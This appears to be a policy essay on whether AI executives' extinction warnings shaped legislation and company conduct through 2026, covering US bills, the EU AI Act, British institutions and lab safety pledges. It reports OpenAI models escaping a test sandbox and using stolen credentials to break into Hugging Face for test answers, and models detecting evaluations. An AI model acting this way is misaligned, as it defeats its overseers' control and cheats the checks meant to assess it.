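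In an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, the foundation found that 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. Respondents were much less critical than Quinnipiac's, perhaps because the question was about developers and not company leaders, or because the survey included Europeans and took place a year earlier.

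The consultancy Engagious came closest to testing the executives as messengers. In its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script arguing for AI safety rules. In July the script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face. Participants who might have dismissed a catastrophe as far-fetched took it more seriously, and many were horrified.

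This suggests that people find an incident more persuasive than an executive's word, which is plausible but far from proven. The groups were small, nobody randomly assigned participants to the two scripts, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. Engagious was also trying to find a message that worked. The July groups supported all six regulations that Engagious described to them, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so a politician who wanted votes for such rules may not have needed the executives' warnings.

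## Did governments adopt what the executives asked for?

In December 2026 the United States did not require companies to hold a federal licence to build or release an AI model, although Altman had proposed one to the Senate three and a half years earlier. Governments had repeated the executives' warnings and set up bodies to study and test AI, but binding limits were rarer. The main ones, in the European Union and a few American states, took a different form from any that the three executives had suggested.

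A government can repeat a warning, create a body to advise on the danger or test models, or set a binding limit, with penalties for companies that break it. Repeating the warning is moral support in Roe's sense. For a proposal like Altman's, only a binding limit counts as full formal support, because an advisory body cannot refuse anyone a licence. Hassabis mainly asked for scientific bodies, so a new body could meet most of his request.

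A government can dismiss the warnings and still assess the risks. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A few weeks later he launched a "Super Intelligence Force" to assess AI's risks and opportunities.

### The licence that Congress never wrote

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the hearing with Altman, quickly took up the idea of a licence. On 8 September 2023 they announced a framework for an AI law. Its main proposal was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

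The senators' proposed licence would have covered more models than Altman's. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quotes them naming GPT-4 as a model that would need one, whereas Altman had told Senator Hirono that licences were for more advanced systems. The senators also included models for risky uses such as facial recognition, which was closer to IBM's approach. The Georgetown University research centre CSET lists the framework's other four parts as liability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children, and none of the five headings mentions catastrophe.

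Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, but the framework never became law. A year later AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as neither enacted nor finalized. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had meanwhile held a series of closed forums on AI, and in May 2024 he and three colleagues published a plan that called for billions of dollars of research but not for licences. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a different bill that would have required developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. This requirement would have worked much like a licence, but Congress did not pass the bill either.

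The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023. President Biden's executive order that October made some reporting compulsory, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Amodei got somewhat more of what he asked for. He had suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee the testing of models, and in November 2023 the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute there. The point of his proposal was to make testing compulsory, but companies did not have to submit their models to the new institute.

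He had also wanted to keep advanced chips from adversaries. The government was already restricting their sale to China nine months before he testified, so his warning cannot have started that policy. The restrictions later weakened when, in December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then.

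### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed stronger measures in 2026. The table compares the main frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two others.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) |
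| What developers would have to do | Publish safety frameworks, undergo audits, report incidents | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | Pause advanced development until federal rules exist, get approval before deployment, never build superintelligence |
| What the government could do | Suspend a model if a catastrophe is imminent | Order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Withhold approval, have dangerous abilities removed, supervise the destruction of superintelligence |
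| Position in autumn 2026 | In committee in early September | Lieu wanted it passed by the end of the session | Sponsors unveiled it on 23 September; little chance in that Congress |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest of the three to ordinary regulation. Its duties depend on a company's size, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when deploying it. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest developers would need a permanent outside assessor with access at any time to unredacted records.

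Altman had asked for licensing, safety standards and independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would require the audits and let a Commerce Department official set minimum standards for the frameworks, but it would license only the assessors. The assessors would judge whether, given a company's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Gary Marcus had proposed a similar test to the Senate in 2023, but he wanted companies to pass it before a wide release. Under the Act, the government could stop a model over catastrophic risk only if the danger was imminent.

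In such an emergency the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Defying the order could cost the company up to $10 million a day. Hashim points out that Anthropic's leaked October draft would have required the government to persuade a federal court first, with no deference to the government's judgement.

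The thresholds partly address the fear that safety rules will crush small competitors. The official could raise them but not lower them, so cheaper training alone would not bring more startups under the strictest duties. However, because of the revenue test, a laboratory that spent billions of dollars on superintelligence but sold nothing would not need a safety framework or an audit, though the emergency powers would still apply to it.

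Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the kill switch as a requirement for the most powerful systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown. A kill switch is useful while a model runs on computers that its developer controls, but it would do much less about a model that had copied itself elsewhere, which is one of the dangers Altman had wanted to test for.

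Sanders made the most direct use of the executives' warnings. In a statement quoted by TheWrap, he pointed out that the heads of the biggest AI developers openly admitted they did not fully understand their own technology, and concluded that it was irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. The executives had used much the same admission to argue that governments should regulate them while they continued developing it.

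Sanders's bill is the only one of the three that includes both a new agency and federal approval before deployment, so in that respect it is the closest to Altman's 2023 proposal. But it adds a pause and a permanent ban, neither of which Altman wanted. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

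The ban covers more than its title suggests, because its sponsors define superintelligence to include a system that merely matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people in the field would call that AGI, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind were openly trying to build.

Some of the companies' employees endorsed the ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of current development. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, replied that a ban would be a "profound mistake" because China would not stop. That is a serious objection to a ban in the United States alone, though the bill would also direct the government to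 seek international agreements.

The same report judged that Congress had done little to restrain the industry despite warnings from company leaders. As of mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee since the start of the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

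Democrats then won both chambers in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, now the House Democrats' caucus chair, wanted his bill passed before the new Congress met in January, when unfinished bills lapse. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That figure combines two subjects, so it may include voters who were angry about their electricity bills but had no opinion on superintelligence.

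### Voluntary rules in Washington, binding ones in the states

Trump preferred to let the companies police themselves. In June 2026 he signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, ArcaMax reported. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. In 2023 Altman had asked for independent audits, but as a condition of a licence that the government could revoke.

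*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, which was to deliver its assessment within 120 days. The force is therefore an advisory body.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June order suspending foreigners' access to two Anthropic models was binding, but it covered one company's products under export law and set no general safety standard.

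California, New York and Illinois went further than Congress by passing laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines for violations, but does not make them wait for permission. The FRONTIER Act would add new rules but also override closely related state laws like these.

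### Britain: a summit and an institute

On 24 May 2023, six days before the extinction statement appeared, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It mentioned possible international cooperation on safety and regulation, but the only specific measures it included were voluntary ones that the laboratories were considering.

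Sunak adopted the language of extinction more fully than any other head of government at the time. In a speech on 26 October, he read out the whole extinction statement, which he attributed to hundreds of AI experts. He added that people need not lose sleep over the danger and that he did not want to be alarmist. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate, asking how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

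In that speech, he said companies should not be "marking their own homework" by testing the safety of their own models. He announced the AI Safety Institute, which gave the government its own staff to test and understand advanced models. This was a serious attempt to reduce the state's dependence on the executives' word, but the institute had no power to stop a model's release.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei attended the summit Sunak held the following week at Bletchley Park. Before it began, leading companies published their safety policies at his government's request. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that governments should help test new models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding.

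More than 100 organizations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their concern about access was reasonable, since the companies helped shape the agreement on how governments would examine them. But without a law that compels testing, a government needs the developer's consent to test a model before release.

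The 28 countries and the EU that signed the Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a milder phrase than "extinction". They also supported an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio. This was close to the assessment body Hassabis had called for days earlier, though much smaller than the IPCC.

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had introduced no bill to do so, and it had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

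### Von der Leyen's speech and the AI Act

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament, crediting it to AI developers, academics and experts. She proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, six weeks before Hassabis publicly suggested one. She also urged the Parliament and the member states to finish the AI Act.

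Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that seconds after the quotation, she praised the voluntary rules companies had accepted in the United States. He adds that she pushed to water down much of the AI Act "a few months later". This timing is misleading, because the Commission's main proposal to weaken and delay parts of the Act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. The final text negotiators agreed in December 2023 was stricter on general-purpose models than the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which had no separate rules for them.

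The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine companies for breaking them began a year later. The US Congress has not passed binding limits of this kind, but the Act does not require developers to get a licence.

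The extinction statement cannot have caused many of the changes to the EU's AI Act. On 11 May 2023, five days before Altman testified, two committees of the European Parliament had already voted for duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Negotiators added the special category for the most powerful models that autumn, after von der Leyen's speech, and the Act's preamble mentions losing control of a model. The warnings may have influenced these parts of the Act, but no public document shows that they did. OpenAI had also been lobbying for lighter duties on its existing models.

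### What else explains the action?

ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation. Legislators in all three places could see the technology for themselves by early 2023, and many would have wanted to act whatever the executives said. Academics and campaigners were also issuing warnings. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act called for a global summit in response to the pause letter, which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed.

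The best evidence that the executives influenced a government is Sunak's response. He met them, mentioned existential threats for the first time immediately afterwards and announced the summit two weeks later. But he had set up a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April, a month before the meeting, and it later became the institute. The executives probably had more effect on how Sunak described the danger than on his decision to spend money on it.

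The words that Sunak and von der Leyen quoted clearly came from the extinction statement. Both leaders credited experts generally, and Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. It is hard to say whether either leader would have quoted a sentence that only the three executives had signed.

Licensing had other advocates. Marcus and Graham raised it at the same hearing as Altman, and a month later, in June 2023, CSET's director told a House committee that a new agency might need to license AI software. Altman's testimony may have made the idea easier to propose, but Andrew Tutt, a legal scholar, had already argued in 2016 that an agency should approve some algorithms before release.

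Newer events explain the 2026 bills better than the 2023 warnings do. In April 2026, Anthropic told the government that its Mythos model was too dangerous for public release. Steidler, in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, calls the model essential to understanding why legislation was needed. This was still a warning from an AI company, but it was about a model that existed. Hashim thinks that summer's incidents of AI systems escaping control, along with warnings from employees, changed the politics further. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act before most of these incidents and warnings, when, in his view, AI safety was a much less prominent political issue.

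### Too much attention to speculative threats, or too little law?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the story of catastrophic AI was already shaping policy and locking in political choices. They cite von der Leyen's speech, California's failed SB 1047 and Bengio's appointment to lead a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also report that critics think such proposals steer American debate towards speculative future threats and away from immediate harms.

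Their evidence shows that people worried about extinction gained access and influenced the language of policy. It is less convincing about results, since SB 1047 never became law. Their claim that Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped make existential risk central to American policymaking is even less convincing, because Andreessen mocked the warnings and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

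Kayser-Bril argues that policymakers used to mean documented harms when they talked about AI risk, and cites American documents from 2016. The Obama administration discussed superintelligent machines in a report that year, but concluded that long-term concerns about them should have little impact on current policy. This supports his view that official attention shifted, but it doesn't show that the executives caused the shift or that governments would otherwise have regulated present harms.

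The opposing view, that governments listened but did little, fits the record in Congress better. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that lawmakers still had no consensus and that Trump opposed regulation. Even if the warnings drew Congress's attention away from bias and deepfakes, it did not pass a law to address the risk of extinction.

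European legislators regulated both kinds of danger in one law, the AI Act. It sets rules for the most powerful models, restricts facial recognition, and sets requirements for systems that companies use to hire people or decide on loans. Britain is a better example for the critics, because Sunak quoted a warning of extinction while declining to regulate AI at all. But his government had already decided against a new AI law in a March 2023 policy paper, two months before he met the three executives.

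## Have the companies built AI as if the warnings were true?

The companies have only partly acted as if the warnings were true. After 2023 all three kept building more powerful models, and each weakened or fell short of its safety promises. They also made some real sacrifices, such as holding back finished products. Their continued building is weak evidence of what their leaders believed, because a company that feared extinction might carry on if it thought its competitors would. How they treated promises they could easily have kept is better evidence.

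Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post at the time, quoted by TheWrap, he wrote that people often respond to the warnings by asking, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" He answered that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes, he wrote, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

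### The case for building it first

Anthropic's leaders have defended that position since they founded the company, and Altman reasoned in much the same way before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he told Elon Musk, in an email that later came out in a lawsuit, that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

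1. Somebody will build extremely powerful AI before long, whether or not this company takes part.
2. A catastrophe is less likely if the leading developer is careful.
3. This company is more careful than the one that would otherwise lead.
4. Taking part does not speed up the race, or erode the company's own caution, enough to cancel the benefit.
5. Therefore a catastrophe is less likely if the company takes part.

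Whether a careful company reduces the risk by entering the race depends partly on how much it speeds the race up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless developer leads and 10 percent if a careful one does, and that a careful company has a one in three chance of leading if it enters. At the same speed, its entry would lower the overall risk from 20 percent to about 17. But another competitor also leaves everyone less time for safety work. If that raises both risks by more than a fifth, the world would have been safer without the careful company.

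The industry's history suggests that this effect is large. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google, and Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly over how seriously it took safety. Each move created another competitor. The founders may have been right about the companies that worried them, but they ended up in a race in which each company could cite the others as its reason for not stopping. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that inside Anthropic there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

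The best point in the argument's favour is that a company at the frontier can learn and do things that outsiders can't. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This may be why he did not sign the pause letter in March 2023. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, but researchers can study these dangerous systems only because companies like his built them.

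### Risking other people's lives

The argument could be right about the probabilities and still leave open whether a company may impose such a risk on everyone else. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger could get off the plane, but nobody can opt out of human extinction, and the companies did not ask for anyone's consent.

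The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing people to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, since most people benefit from roads and the law limits how dangerously anyone may drive. Building superintelligence seems to fail it, because a few companies choose the level of risk and their shareholders get an outsized share of the reward.

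Amodei emphasizes what everyone else would gain. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay could therefore lead to more deaths. But about 60 million people die each year, and lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. A year's delay that achieved this would be worth it even if AI could have prevented every death that year.

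Moral philosophers have long discussed the claim that somebody worse would do the work anyway. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but could get a job researching them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. A utilitarian would probably tell George to accept, but Williams thought this ignored a person's special responsibility for what he himself does. The AI companies have a weaker case than George, because he would help by working slowly, while OpenAI and Anthropic have worked faster than almost anyone.

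Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported that one of them, Arthur Compton, told her he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Another, Hans Bethe, later said there had never been any such danger. Still, a 10 percent risk of extinction is more than 30,000 times the risk Compton was supposedly willing to accept.

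### What a race can excuse

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing whatever the others do. If the others slow down, it takes the lead, and if they race, it avoids falling behind. So they all race, though they would all be better off if everyone slowed down. An executive who is terrified of extinction might therefore act the same way as one who thinks only about revenue.

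The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma may be too kind to the executives. Someone who thinks the race could kill him has little to gain by racing on after everyone else has slowed down. His position is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as he is confident that the others will. The players mainly need reassurance, rather than the enforcement a prisoner's dilemma requires. Executives who really expect a catastrophe should therefore welcome any reliable way to check that their competitors have slowed down. They should also keep the safety promises that hardly affect their position in the race.

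Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that competition is the main explanation. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow type of system, agents that run for days unsupervised with hacking tools and few restrictions. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic could stop developing these agents "with essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". He guesses that they continue because their leaders expect superintelligence to either heal or destroy the world. The revenue estimate is doubtful, because businesses value coding agents partly for working unattended. If he is right about the motive, though, the executives believe their own warnings.

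### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, to use over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added computing power. If the total tripled within a year, the pledge would be less than 7 percent of it.

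Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got even that much, citing sources who said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The remaining researchers moved to other teams, so OpenAI did not abandon safety research altogether. OpenAI wanted the computing power for other things because of competition, but it already knew about that competition when it chose the figure and could have promised less.

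In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It has never done so, even though its competitors include a company founded by its safety-minded former employees. The charter left OpenAI to judge when the condition applied.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems in search of the test's answers. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI did not say whether the episode had crossed it.

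OpenAI did shut down and encrypt the more capable of the two models, a research prototype. Altman said the company had also paused its own testing while it improved security, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. These steps probably involved some sacrifice, but they fall well short of pausing development.

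### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice in 2022, before most people had heard of the company. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, that spring, but chose to use it for safety research instead of selling it, because it did not want to accelerate the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and came to dominate the market. Anthropic may have given up an enormous head start, and its decision to wait is better evidence that its leaders believed in the danger than anything they signed in 2023.

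In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safety levels modelled on those for biological laboratories. If a model became dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards that Anthropic did not have ready, the company would stop training more powerful models until it did. The policy led Anthropic to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. But days before the release, Anthropic relaxed the policy's security rules so that it no longer had to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders.

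The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned the policy's unilateral commitment to stop. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would publish regular risk reports and would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

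Competition explains this change almost completely, so the change is weak evidence that Anthropic had stopped believing in the danger. But it does show that the promise was weaker than it had seemed. Anthropic knew about the race when it made the commitment, and a promise to stop matters only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. By September 2026 the company may have met its new conditions for a delay, because many observers thought it was leading the race and its own head of alignment science was warning of extinction.

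### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, after the other two companies had published theirs. It listed "critical capability levels", such as the ability to give serious help with a biological attack, at which a model would need extra safeguards. In a February 2025 revision, the company wrote that its adoption of these safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI added a comparable clause to its own policy in April 2025. By early 2026, all three companies had made their promises partly conditional on what their competitors did.

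One lapse by Google is harder to blame on competition. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other leading developers promised to be open about how they assessed severe risks. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. A few pages about tests it had already run would hardly have helped a competitor. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise. Google said that it was honouring its commitments, and had earlier described the first release as experimental.

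In February 2025 Google also dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Both prohibitions were among the "red lines" that had set DeepMind apart in 2023. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which mentioned global competition for leadership in AI.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in became public, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can follow.

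The list of signatories that akrolsmir (2026) copied that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounts for 533 of the entries, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The signatories include Amodei, several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the prominent signatories Nolan names.

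Signing required very little of the companies, because the letter did not ask any of them to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that the signatories did not want a pause. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" in her comment on the letter and thought it might never be needed. In terms of securitization theory, the signatories wanted governments to prepare an extraordinary measure but not use it yet.

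The letter was still more specific than the extinction statement, and it named the industry's speed as part of the problem. Some signatories criticized their employers. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, which is the kind of reassurance players in a stag hunt need. He also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

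### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon, who had signed the letter, resigned six weeks later. On 8 September he wrote in seven posts on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, he also wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. This implies that the public warnings were too mild, whereas critics usually dismiss them as hype.

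His accusations were narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to happen because people under pressure to race have to "cut corners". He was also alarmed that models could now detect when researchers were testing them, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track to". He considered the risk from existing models low but worried about what might follow if AI began improving itself.

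Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that senior employees of AI companies were generally more worried than junior ones. He said developers kept building AI because of "a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief" that less responsible competitors would otherwise build it first. Anthropic's official argument for building AI relies on the belief about competitors.

Coxon's opening post had 169 million views within five days. Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. paddo thinks Coxon's post drew more because his colleagues confirmed what he said. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, points instead to public anger about data centres and to "availability cascades", in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it. As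 he notes, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't judge the danger from the number of views.

### Candour or promotion?

Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that might value it at $2 trillion. At that price, a 1 percent holding would be worth $20 billion. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but a co-founder with that holding would still keep $4 billion.

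Coxon had much less to gain. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company too. He was at Anthropic for about four months by his own account, and as little as six weeks by others, and he worked on training models rather than on safety. This limits what he could have seen there, but his colleagues' confirmation makes that limitation less important.

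Critics also noticed how well Coxon had organized his exit. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive report quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before he joined OpenAI, and was not simply frightened by what he saw at work. Goertzel, who has long run AI projects of his own, admits that some of the funding details in his own account are online gossip, and he thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Coxon could have planned the publicity carefully and still believed what he said. But if he was already worried before he entered the industry, his case is weaker evidence that seeing the models up close frightens people.

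Hubinger's motives are harder to judge because he stayed at Anthropic, but he was more likely being candid than promoting the company. He had studied this danger before Anthropic existed, and few marketing departments would tell investors that their firm had no plan for its most important problem. Securities law also restricts how companies promote themselves before a share sale, so a planned stunt would have been risky. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) rejects the claim that AI will exterminate humanity but accepts that staff at both companies had confirmed Coxon's account of what they feared.

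### The call for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

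He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other leaders responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

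| | What he said on 12 September | What he committed his company to | Business interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "We must slow the pace" | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic was about to sell shares |
| Altman | Agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | Outside evaluators; no share sale in 2026 | OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for customers and capital |
| Hassabis | The essay "points towards the right path" | Nothing specific | Google's AI business |
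| Musk | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific | Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres |

Admitting evaluators is a real concession, because they could report a company that broke its promises. Their presence could also reassure competitors that a slowdown was genuine. But it doesn't slow anything by itself, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but they differed on whether to pause development, the step that would cost the companies the most money.

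Postponing the share sale may have been the costlier decision. Altman said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He may have had other reasons to wait, but his argument is sound, since public shareholders tend to punish a company that gives up revenue. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November. Although it is a public benefit corporation, its leaders would now disappoint many more investors if they slowed down.

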